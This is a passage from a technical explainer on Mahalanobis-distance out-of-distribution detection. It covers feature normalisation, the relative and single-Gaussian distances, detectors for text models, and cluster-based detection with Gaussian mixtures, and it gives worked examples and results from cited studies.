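Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B features of every NINCO image by α and left the ID features unchanged. At α = 2, the detector flagged every NINCO image as OOD. From about α = 0.5 down to α = 0, it accepted all of them as ID. If the ID features had formed tight clusters around the class means, the origin, where α = 0 places the NINCO features, would have been far from every cluster.

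Feature length is a confounder because it changes the score without reliably indicating whether an input is OOD. Müller and Hein found that NINCO images often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, while noise images tend to have shorter ones. The threshold can't allow for this difference because its direction depends on the kind of OOD image.

### Dividing each vector by its length

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, removes length altogether. It replaces every feature vector by

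$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

and then fits the class means and the shared covariance matrix to these normalised vectors. New inputs get the same treatment before scoring. The method needs no retraining and has no settings to tune.

Suppose, for example, that images have two features and a class has four training images with features (24, 7), (24, −7), (4, 0) and (4, 0). A second class has the same features with the sign of the first reversed. The class means are (14, 0) and (−14, 0), and the shared variances are 100 and 24.5, with no covariance. A one-colour image has the features (0, 1).

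After each vector is divided by its length, the first class has the vectors (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28), (1, 0) and (1, 0). Its mean is (0.98, 0), and the shared variances are 0.0004 and 0.0392.

| Input | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two training images | (24, ±7) | 3 | 3 |
| Two training images | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One-colour image | (0, 1) | 2 | 2,427 |
| Very long vector | (240, 0) | 511 | 1 |

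Before the change, the one-colour image has a smaller distance than half of the training images, although its features point in a direction that neither class uses. After the change, its distance is by far the largest of any input. It is so large because these few training vectors hardly vary in direction. The last row shows a drawback of the change, which is that a vector almost ten times as long as any in training now passes because it points the same way as the first class.

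On real networks, normalising brought the quantile plots closer to the diagonal and made the class variances more alike. SwinV2-B's false alarms came from 728 classes, up from 634 before normalising. The next table lists the deviation scores and the FPR95 on NINCO for eight networks, all pretrained on a larger image collection before training on ImageNet.

| Network | Deviation before | Deviation after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
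|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ViT-B16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B16, miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

In every network where normalising made the variances more alike, detection also improved. But the deviation score does not predict how well the plain detector works across networks. ConvNeXtV2-B has unequal variances but a lower FPR95 than the augreg ViT, while the miil ViT has more equal variances than most but an FPR95 of 56.2%. Unequal covariances can therefore be only part of the reason the detector fails.

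The last four networks have the same architecture. The augreg and augreg2 versions also come from the same pretrained network and differ only in the learning rate and image augmentation used to fine-tune it on ImageNet. The augreg2 version is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its FPR95 with the plain distance is more than twice that of the augreg version. So whether the Gaussian model fits depends on training details that someone who downloads a network may not know. Müller and Hein do not explain why the augreg recipe produces features that fit the model so well.

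### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet models on five collections of OOD photographs from the OpenOOD benchmark. Two of the collections, NINCO and SSB-hard, are near OOD, and the other three are far OOD.

| Average over 44 models | Plain distance | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, all five collections | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| FPR95, near OOD | 62.5% | 52.9% |
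| FPR95, far OOD | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| AUROC, all five collections | 89.1% | 91.2% |

FPR95 fell for 41 of the 44 models, but the detector with normalised features still accepts more than half of the near OOD images on average. Normalising helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, reducing its FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. This distance also uses a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

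Without one network, the average gain would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6. That network is a ResNet50 whose contrastive training already compares features by direction, and normalising reduced its FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%. On NINCO, the plain distance had an AUROC of 48.2% on this network, slightly worse than chance, and normalising raised it to 88.1%. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, the 2026 study of brain recordings, also reports that the plain distance did worse than chance under one filter.

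The covariance matrix still adds useful information after normalisation removes the length of the features. Müller and Hein compared the normalised Mahalanobis distance with the simpler cosine score, which measures only the angle between an input's features and a vector for each class. On SwinV2-B and NINCO, the cosine score had an FPR95 of 45.9%, compared with 31.3% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance. Other scores based on angles, including nearest-neighbour methods, did better than the normalised Mahalanobis distance on NINCO for only two of the 44 models.

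The improvement is not confined to ImageNet. On eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, normalising lowered the average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%.

Three ImageNet models got worse with normalising, on average over the five collections. Two are augreg ViTs, whose FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. Müller and Hein explain that the feature lengths of these networks already vary little and do not affect the score, so normalising has nothing to correct. This explains why normalising didn't help, but not why it made the results worse. Perhaps length carries a little useful information in these networks, and normalising removes it.

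The third is an ordinary ResNet50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Müller and Hein give no reason, but their separate results for near and far OOD images show that the loss came from far OOD images, where FPR95 worsened from 32.2% to 43.0%. On near OOD images, it improved from 75.5% to 65.4%. The larger ResNet101 shows the same pattern, improving from 73.1% to 58.7% on near OOD images and worsening from 27.7% to 33.4% on far OOD images. Feature length seems to help these older convolutional networks detect far OOD images.

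The blank images that motivated the remedy come from a set of 17 tests that use artificial images, such as noise or plain colours. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is 10% or more. The plain distance failed 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B, 5 on ConvNeXtV2-B and 14 on a ViT pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. With normalised features, it passed all 17 tests on all three models.

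In the full list of 39 models, however, 20 still fail at least one test after normalising. ConvNeXt-B fails 15 tests, down from 16, while a DeiT3-B16 trained only on ImageNet fails 15, up from 14. A SwinV2-B trained only on ImageNet fails 6, down from 12. Sixteen of the 20 models had no training on a larger image collection. Short feature vectors are therefore one reason artificial images pass as familiar, but many networks must have other reasons too.

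### Using the distances to the other classes

Kim and Yoon found that the distances to the other classes, which the nearest-class score ignores, also help detect OOD images. An ID image is usually close to one class and far from all the others. An OOD image more often lies at a moderate distance from many classes, so its distances vary less.

Suppose that a network has four classes. An ID image has squared distances of 2, 10, 10 and 10, and an OOD image has 2, 5, 5 and 5. The nearest-class score is 2 for both. But the variance of the four distances is 12 for the ID image and about 1.7 for the OOD image. MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's detector, normalises the features and subtracts a multiple of this variance from the score:

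$$D_{\text{MahaVar}}=\min_c d_c-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

With α = 0.1, the ID image scores 0.8 and the OOD image 1.8, so the detector can now separate them.

Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse, a tendency that networks show late in training. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means move to positions that are all equally far apart. If the contraction were complete and the means were a distance K apart, an ID image would have a squared distance of 0 to its own class and K² to each of the other C − 1. The variance of these distances is

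$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}$$

They prove that the variance stays close to this value when the features of each class lie within a small radius of their mean, and that it exceeds the variance for any OOD image whose features are nearly at right angles to every class mean. The second result does not cover OOD images whose features point towards one of the classes. To cover those, they need a stronger assumption about where ID features lie, which they describe as an idealised limit.

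The equal spacing requires at least C − 1 features, because no more than m + 1 points can all be equally far apart in m dimensions. ViT-B has 768 features for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so its class means cannot all be equally spaced. On ViT-B, the variance term raised the AUROC by only 0.3 points over Mahalanobis++. The gain was 1.2 points on both ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, and Swin-B, which has 1,024. These results agree with the theory, but they cover only three networks.

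Averaged over these networks and five OOD collections, FPR95 was 62.9% for the plain distance, 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.7% for MahaVar. Most of the improvement therefore comes from normalising, and Kim and Yoon's results confirm its benefit in a separate study. The variance works only as a supplement, since its FPR95 was 88.9% when used alone. Kim and Yoon also found that normalising helped on smaller images. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 from 90.7% to 70.3%, and the variance term lowered it further to 68.0%.

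MahaVar also brings back a setting, α, that needs OOD data to tune. Kim and Yoon chose α for each ImageNet network using validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of their five test datasets. This could explain part of the small gain over Mahalanobis++. They also tried a ratio-based version without α. On ResNet-50 it did slightly better than the tuned version, with an FPR95 of 40.0% against 41.3%, which suggests that the other distances are informative even without tuning.

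### Measuring the features before choosing a detector

If a detector's success depends on how the features are arranged, measuring that arrangement might make it possible to choose a detector in advance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a variant of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They computed eight measures of neural collapse from the training features and final-layer weights, such as how compact the classes are relative to the distances between them. For every training method they tried, the correlation between these measures and the ranking of detectors was between 0.37 and 0.70.

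They then trained a simple model to turn the eight measurements into a shortlist of promising detectors. They trained it on one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18, without using OOD data from the new network. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best available detector than any fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. However, this comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best detector, which someone without OOD data could not identify.

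Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, like Müller and Hein, attribute the Mahalanobis detector's early failures on ImageNet to the arrangement of the raw features, not to the idea of measuring distance to the classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's eight measurements describe how compact the classes are, how the class means are arranged and how well the final layer's weights line up with those means. They do not test whether the classes are Gaussian, so a network can do well on all eight and still have heavy-tailed features. Anyone who wants to use the Mahalanobis distance on a new network also needs to check its feature lengths and class variances, which requires only the training data.

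## One Gaussian for all the training data

The Mahalanobis detector needs a class label for every training image. We can test what the labels contribute by fitting one Gaussian to all the training features without them and measuring how much worse detection gets. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried this in 2020, and detection hardly got worse on most of their tests.

### A score without labels

The single-Gaussian score, which they call the marginal Mahalanobis distance, needs only the mean μ_0 of all the training feature vectors and their covariance matrix Σ_0 around that mean. The score of a new input is its squared distance from μ_0:

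$$d_0=(z-\mu_0)^T\,\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with street numbers from SVHN as the OOD data, the distance to the nearest class and the single-Gaussian score both had an AUROC of 93.92%. With Lee and colleagues' two refinements, the perturbed input and the combined layers, the AUROC was 99.14% for the nearest-class distance and 99.10% for the single Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi then ran both scores with these refinements on 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset. When they tuned on samples of the OOD data, the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.8 points.

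The labels had a larger effect in harder tests, where they sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When the detector was tuned on street numbers and tested on LSUN's photographs of scenes, removing the labels raised the AUROC from 43.4% to 76.7% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 98.4% to 93.0% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. For DeepFool, an attack that makes very small changes to an image, removing the labels lowered the AUROC on the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 85.3% to 73.5%.

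Simple geometry explains much of the similarity. The overall covariance matrix is the shared one plus a term for the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^T$$

Ten class means can differ in at most nine independent directions. If we rescale the features so that the shared covariance is the same in every direction, the extra term affects only those nine. In the other 503 of the ResNet's 512 directions, all the means coincide, so these directions add the same amount to both scores, about 503 for a typical ID image, give or take 32. Labels therefore change the ranking of images only if they make a large difference in the remaining nine. With 100 classes, the two scores still agree exactly in at least 413 directions.

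### Directions that classification hardly uses

Kamoi and Kobayashi wanted to know which directions the detector relies on. They sorted the principal directions from the largest variance to the smallest and computed partial distances, which keep only the terms for a chosen set S of directions:

$$d_S=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

As before, y_i is the input's deviation along direction i, and λ_i is the variance there. The paper splits the directions after the ninth. It describes this choice as arbitrary, but the first nine directions explain about 70% of the variance. The ID data are again CIFAR-10 images, and the OOD data are images of street numbers.

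| Score (2020) | Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest class | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Distance to nearest class | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Distance to nearest class | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Single Gaussian | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Single Gaussian | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | all 512 | 89.33% |

Leaving out the nine directions with the most variance does not make detection worse, even though classification depends mostly on them. A logistic regression on all 512 directions classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and one on the first nine did equally well. One on the other 503 classified only 20.5% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

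So the detector can rely almost entirely on information the classifier hardly uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that street numbers vary more than CIFAR-10 images in the low-variance directions. The Mahalanobis distance divides deviations in these directions by a small standard deviation, so even a small absolute difference adds a lot to the distance. The Euclidean distance doesn't do this division, which may be why it performs worse.

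This finding conflicts with the original argument for the detector, which derived the distance from a softmax classifier. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the single-Gaussian score with ODIN, which is based on softmax confidence, and usually got a better detector. The combination would have helped little if the distance and softmax confidence relied on the same information. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tuned on street numbers, it raised the AUROC for scenes from 71.6% to 84.5%, but on the ResNet it lowered the AUROC from 76.7% to 56.4%.

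The comparison of partial distances is uneven, with 503 directions on one side and nine on the other. It shows that the low-variance directions are sufficient together, but it provides little evidence of how informative any one of them is. The pattern also depends on how the network was trained. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested networks that learn to compare images by distance instead of sorting them into fixed classes. For one of these, a Matching Network trained on handwritten characters, the single-Gaussian score had an AUROC of 57.5%, compared with 72.4% for the Euclidean distance. For an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, the single-Gaussian score was better, with 80.7% compared with 47.5%.

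### The opposite result on near OOD images

Images of street numbers are far OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) repeated the tests on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Both datasets contain the same style of small photograph but in different categories, so CIFAR-10 images are near OOD for this network.

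Here the labels made a large difference. The AUROC was 74.9% for the distance to the nearest class and only 52.9%, close to chance, for the single Gaussian. The partial distances also behaved in the opposite way. When Ren and colleagues added directions one by one, starting with the one of largest variance, the AUROC rose to 79.7% at 76 directions and then fell. When they instead removed the directions of largest variance, it fell with each removal.

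They explain this by noting that the distance adds up contributions from every direction. In the 120 directions with the most variance, OOD images were farther from the mean than ID images on average. In the remaining directions the two groups looked alike, so those directions added only noise, and there were enough of them to hide the difference in the first 120.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They drew two classes with 1,024 features and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each feature. The class means were −1 and 1 on the first feature and 0 on all the others. The OOD inputs were centred at −3 and 3 on the first feature but otherwise matched the ID inputs. Their centres were therefore eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to the squared distance. But the sum over the other 1,023 features has a standard deviation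 of about 45. Although the first feature alone separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly, the AUROC was only 83.1%.

Keeping only the best 76 directions would help, but finding that number requires OOD images. Ren and colleagues looked for a correction without a number of directions to choose.

### Subtracting the background

Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the single-Gaussian distance from the distance to each class and keeps the smallest result:

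$$D_{\text{rel}}=\min_c\,(d_c-d_0)$$

If all classes have the same mean in some direction, that direction contributes equally to both distances, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. In the simulation, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 83.1% to 100%.

The argument for the subtraction comes from likelihood ratios. Write p_c for the density of the Gaussian fitted to class c, and p_0 for the density of the single Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared distance plus a constant, so

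$$\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)}=-\tfrac{1}{2}(d_c-d_0)+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}$$

The last term is the same for every input and every class. A small relative distance therefore means that the features are much more likely under some class's Gaussian than under the background model. Two of the same researchers, with other colleagues, found in 2019 that the density from a generative model can be a poor guide to whether an input is OOD, and that dividing it by the density from a background model helps. Here the single Gaussian is the background model, and in Bayesian terms it can represent a class that the network has not seen.

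The idea does not depend on Gaussians. Ren and colleagues modelled the features with a normalising flow, a more flexible density model. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, subtracting a background flow raised the AUROC from 76.1% to 78.3%.

With Gaussians, the gains on networks trained from scratch ranged from small to large:

| ID and OOD data (2021) | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest class | Relative distance |
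|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| DNA of 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

The relative distance beats the plain one everywhere, but on the two image tasks it is less than a point better than softmax confidence.

Ren and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on large datasets, each before and after fine-tuning on the labelled ID data. CLINC, in the last row, consists of requests to a chatbot, some on topics the chatbot doesn't cover.

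| Network and task (2021) | Plain, before | Relative, before | Plain, after fine-tuning | Relative, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| BERT, bacterial DNA | 48.5% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| BERT, CLINC | 75.5% | 92.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |

The correction improves results by 5 to 17 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it helps only on DNA and slightly worsens results on the other three tasks. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the variation unrelated to the classes, so the subtraction has little to correct.

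The DNA task shows another advantage of the relative distance. While a small convolutional network learned to classify the bacteria, the AUROC of the plain distance rose to 66.2% and then fell to 53.1%, even though the classifier's test accuracy kept improving. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with the accuracy and then levelled off. With BERT, the plain distance reached 77.5% early in fine-tuning, higher than the relative distance's final AUROC, but someone without OOD data has no way of knowing when to stop.

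### What the subtraction hides

A small example shows why the two studies came to opposite conclusions. Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means at (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Within each class, both features have variance 1. Across both classes, the mean is (0, 0), and the variance is 1 for the second feature but 26 for the first, because the spread of the class means adds 25.

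The point (8, 0) is three standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so its class distance is 9. Its single-Gaussian distance is 64/26, or about 2.5, which leaves a relative distance of about 6.5. The point (5, 3) also has a class distance of 9, but its single-Gaussian distance is 25/26 + 9, or about 10.0, so its relative distance is about −1.0. The table adds two more points, and its last row gives the threshold for each score if the classes are exactly Gaussian.

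| Features | Nearest class | Single Gaussian | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| (5, 3) | 9 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| (5, 30) | 900 | 901 | −1.0 |
| (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Threshold accepting 95% of ID inputs | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

The single Gaussian flags the two points that deviate along the second feature and accepts the other two. It gives the best possible score to (0, 0), which is midway between the classes and five standard deviations from both. The relative distance does the reverse. The point (5, 30) is thirty standard deviations from anything in the training data, but it gets the same relative distance as the class mean at (5, 0). The second feature does not separate the classes, so the subtraction cancels any deviation along it, however large.

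The same is true in a real network. With C classes, the relative distance depends on at most C − 1 of the rescaled directions, because the class distance and the single-Gaussian distance agree exactly in all the others. For a network with 512 features trained on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the relative distance does not depend on at least 503 of the directions.

The plain class distance flags all four points in this example without the correction, but it can miss OOD inputs when there are more features. Suppose the network has 1,022 more features like the second one. A typical ID input then scores about 1,024, and the 95% threshold rises to about 1,100. An input at 8 on the first feature and typical on all the others scores about 1,032 on average, so the detector usually accepts it. An input at 30 on the second feature still scores more than 1,900. In many dimensions, the plain distance therefore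 detects large anomalies in the shared directions and misses moderate ones in the directions that separate the classes.

This fits both sets of results. A street number looks unlike a CIFAR-10 photograph of any class, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the shared directions are enough to detect it. A CIFAR-10 photograph looks much like a CIFAR-100 photograph and differs mainly in its subject, so its features are more likely to be unusual in the directions that distinguish categories.

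The relative distance is therefore the better choice for near OOD inputs, especially on a pretrained network without fine-tuning. The plain distance is safer if the main worry is a broken sensor or an entirely wrong kind of image. Without labels, the single Gaussian is a reasonable substitute for the plain distance, but only for far OOD inputs. A detector could also flag an input if either its relative distance or its single-Gaussian distance is too large. This would catch all four points in the table but also raise more false alarms.

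Müller and Hein found that normalising the features improves Mahalanobis-based scores, but without such changes the plain distance remains weak on near OOD images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports the plain distance's average AUROC on these images as 68.8% with a ResNet18. Adjusting the covariance matrix dynamically raised this to 79.8% and also improved the relative distance.

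A single Gaussian also gives only one distance, so a detector based on it cannot use the pattern of distances to all the classes, which Kim and Yoon found informative.

### Text models, which have no classes

A model that summarises or translates has no classes, so the nearest-class distance is not available. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used a single Gaussian instead. Their models consist of an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. For each token, a word or part of a word, the encoder's last layer produces a vector h_s called an embedding. Averaging over the L tokens of a text gives one feature vector:

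$$\bar z=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{s=1}^{L}h_s$$

They fitted one Gaussian to these averages for the training inputs and another to the decoder's averages for the reference outputs, such as human-written summaries.

The relative distance needs a second Gaussian as background. Here the first Gaussian already covers all the training data, so Ren and colleagues fitted the background to other text. For summaries they used C4, a large collection of English web pages. This requires extra data but no examples of the OOD texts to be detected later.

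One test used a model that summarises BBC news. When it received articles from CNN, it often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". High perplexity would be an obvious warning sign, since it means the model assigns low probability to its own output. The table compares the AUROC of perplexity with that of the two distances on the input.

| OOD texts (2022) | Perplexity | Single Gaussian | Relative to web text |
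|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Casual chats | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Perplexity does worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model is more confident about them than about BBC articles. The single Gaussian detects chats and stories well but other news poorly, just as it does poorly on near-OOD images. The background Gaussian corrects much of this. A logistic regression trained to tell BBC articles from web text did even better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, scoring 99.7%, but it gave similar scores to other news and to chats. The relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and chats, which is useful if the system should still summarise a CNN article but decline a chat.

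On translation from English to French, the relative distance reached 95.7% for the Koran but only 38.9% for legal texts. The second figure is below chance, which means that legal sentences looked more familiar than ordinary test sentences. The plain distance reached 51.1%, no better than guessing. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, which may explain why they looked familiar. They also replaced the background corpus, a set of web translations, with sentences from C4 and got very similar results.

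### When the average hides the difference

Averaging discards how the tokens differ from one another. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give an example where each text has two tokens with two features each. In ID texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average is near (0, 0) for both kinds of text, so no distance computed from it can separate them, even though no OOD token lies near any ID token.

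Their remedy, AP-OOD, changes how the Mahalanobis distance combines tokens. The usual distance is a sum over m directions:

$$d^2=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w_j^T\bar z-w_j^T\mu\right)^2$$

where w_j can be the j-th principal direction divided by the standard deviation along it. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted average that is different for each direction. This step is called attention pooling. The weight of token s in direction j is

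$$a_{js}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w_j^Th_s)}{\sum_{r}\exp(\beta\,w_j^Th_r)}$$

It computes μ for each direction in the same way, from the tokens of all training texts together. With β = 0, all tokens of a text get equal weight. If the training texts also have equal length, the formula reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. A larger β gives more weight to the tokens that point along w_j.

In the two-token example, with the direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products of w with the tokens of an ID text are 2 and −2. The weights are then 0.982 and 0.018, and the weighted average of the products is about 1.93. For an OOD text, both products are 0, and so is their average. The value for the training data as a whole is also about 1.93, so the squared distance is close to 0 for an ID text and about 3.7 for an OOD text.

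AP-OOD learns its directions w_j by making the average distance of ID texts small, with a penalty that prevents the w_j from shrinking to zero. The language model does not change, so the method is post-hoc. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on the same BBC summariser but left out the chat forum collection, which its publishers had since retracted.

| Input texts, FPR95 (2026) | Single Gaussian | AP-OOD |
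|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit stories | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual chats | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 4.7% |

The paper's main result is a reduction in FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7%, but the 27.8% is for Deep SVDD, a method that learns to map ID data into a small sphere. The relative distance, with 10,000 web texts as background, had an average FPR95 of 22.8%. When Hofmann and colleagues set β to 0 in one configuration of AP-OOD and changed nothing else, FPR95 rose from 4.0% to 58.6%, so most of the improvement comes from the weighting. AP-OOD also adds little computation. It took about 7 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the single Gaussian and about 35 seconds for generating the summaries.

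However, Hofmann and colleagues chose AP-OOD's settings, including β, by how well the detector separated ID texts from web texts in C4. They did not train on the C4 texts or use the test sets to choose settings, but even the version they call unsupervised needed some outside text.

The gains were much smaller on translation. Average FPR95 fell from 80.5% to 75.3% for the input and from 84.3% to 70.4% for the output. Perplexity alone had an average of 77.1% for the output. Based on the input, AP-OOD still accepted 89% of legal texts as in-distribution.

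Hofmann and colleagues also used Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model with no separate encoder. The ID data was the Pile, a very broad collection of text that includes computer code and court opinions. The single Gaussian had an average AUROC of 67.8%, compared with 77.6% for perplexity and 86.7% for AP-OOD. On posts from the forum 4chan, its AUROC was 35.3%, well below chance. A Gaussian wide enough to cover text as varied as the Pile probably also covers much of what lies in between.

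## Clusters in place of class labels

A model that predicts bone age in years has no classes, so a detector can't measure the distance to the nearest class. A single Gaussian fitted to all the training features needs no classes, but it rates the middle of the data as most typical even if no training image lies there. Cluster-based detectors look for groups in the features and measure the distance to the nearest group. The groups need not match any category a person would name. X-rays might group by age, sex or scanner, and any of these divisions is useful if a Gaussian describes each group well.

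Dua and colleagues introduced one such detector, TAP-Mahalanobis, in 2022. It finds the groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which extends the simpler k-means method.

### Two ways to find clusters

K-means divides a set of points into K clusters, where the user chooses K:

1. Choose K starting centres, for example K random training points.
2. Assign every point to the nearest centre by Euclidean distance.
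3. Move each centre to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

As an example, suppose the points are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, with K = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the first centre gets only the point 1, and the second gets the rest and moves to their mean, 7.6. In the next round, the points 2 and 3 are closer to the first centre, so the centres move to 2 and 11, where they stay.

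No step increases the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres, so the algorithm always stops. But it can stop at a poor division, so people usually run it from several starts and keep the division with the smallest sum.

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes the data as a weighted sum of K Gaussians:

$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here π_k is the share of the data in cluster k, and 𝒩 is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. The standard way to fit the model is the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

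1. Start with guesses for the shares, means and covariance matrices, often from k-means.
2. For each training point z_i and each cluster k, compute the probability that the point came from that cluster:

$$r_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}$$

3. Update every cluster, counting each point in proportion to this probability:

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_{ik},\qquad \mu_k=\frac{\sum_i r_{ik}z_i}{\sum_i r_{ik}},\qquad \Sigma_k=\frac{\sum_i r_{ik}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^T}{\sum_i r_{ik}}$$

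4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit to the training data stops improving.

K-means and a GMM can assign the same point to different clusters. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common clusters, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean 20 and standard deviation 10. The point 4 is closer to 0 than to 20, so k-means with centres at the two means assigns it to the narrow cluster. But the point is four standard deviations from the narrow cluster's mean and only 1.6 from the wide cluster's mean. The GMM gives it a 98.8% probability of belonging to the wide cluster.

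### The distance to the nearest cluster

TAP-Mahalanobis works on the features of an already trained model:

1. Collect the features z_i of the training data.
2. Fit a GMM with K clusters and assign every training point to one of them. Write c_i for the cluster of point i and N_c for the number of points in cluster c.
3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of each cluster from its own points:

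$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,c_i=c}z_i,\qquad \Sigma_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,c_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^T$$

4. Score a new input with features z by its smallest squared distance to any cluster:

$$D_{\text{TAP}}=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

With K = 1, this is the single-Gaussian score. If the clusters coincide with the labelled classes, the method differs from the detector of Lee and colleagues only in using a separate covariance matrix for each class.

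The method needs no labels, so it works equally well on a model that predicts age. It also needs only the features of the training data, not the data themselves. Dua and colleagues consider this a privacy advantage, because a hospital could set up the detector without sharing its X-rays.

### Why each cluster gets its own covariance matrix

A shared covariance matrix is a poor fit if two features rise together in one cluster and move in opposite directions in another. Dua and colleagues suspected that the class-conditional detector would then miss OOD inputs close to the classes, and they built artificial data to test this. One dataset has two features and two clusters of 3,000 points each, centred at (5, 8) and (14, 8). Both features have variance 1 in both clusters, but their correlation is −0.8 in the first cluster and +0.8 in the second:

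$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging the two matrices cancels the correlations. The shared matrix is therefore the identity, and the Mahalanobis distance becomes the Euclidean distance. Its contours of equal distance around each cluster are circles, although both clusters are narrow ellipses that slant in opposite directions.

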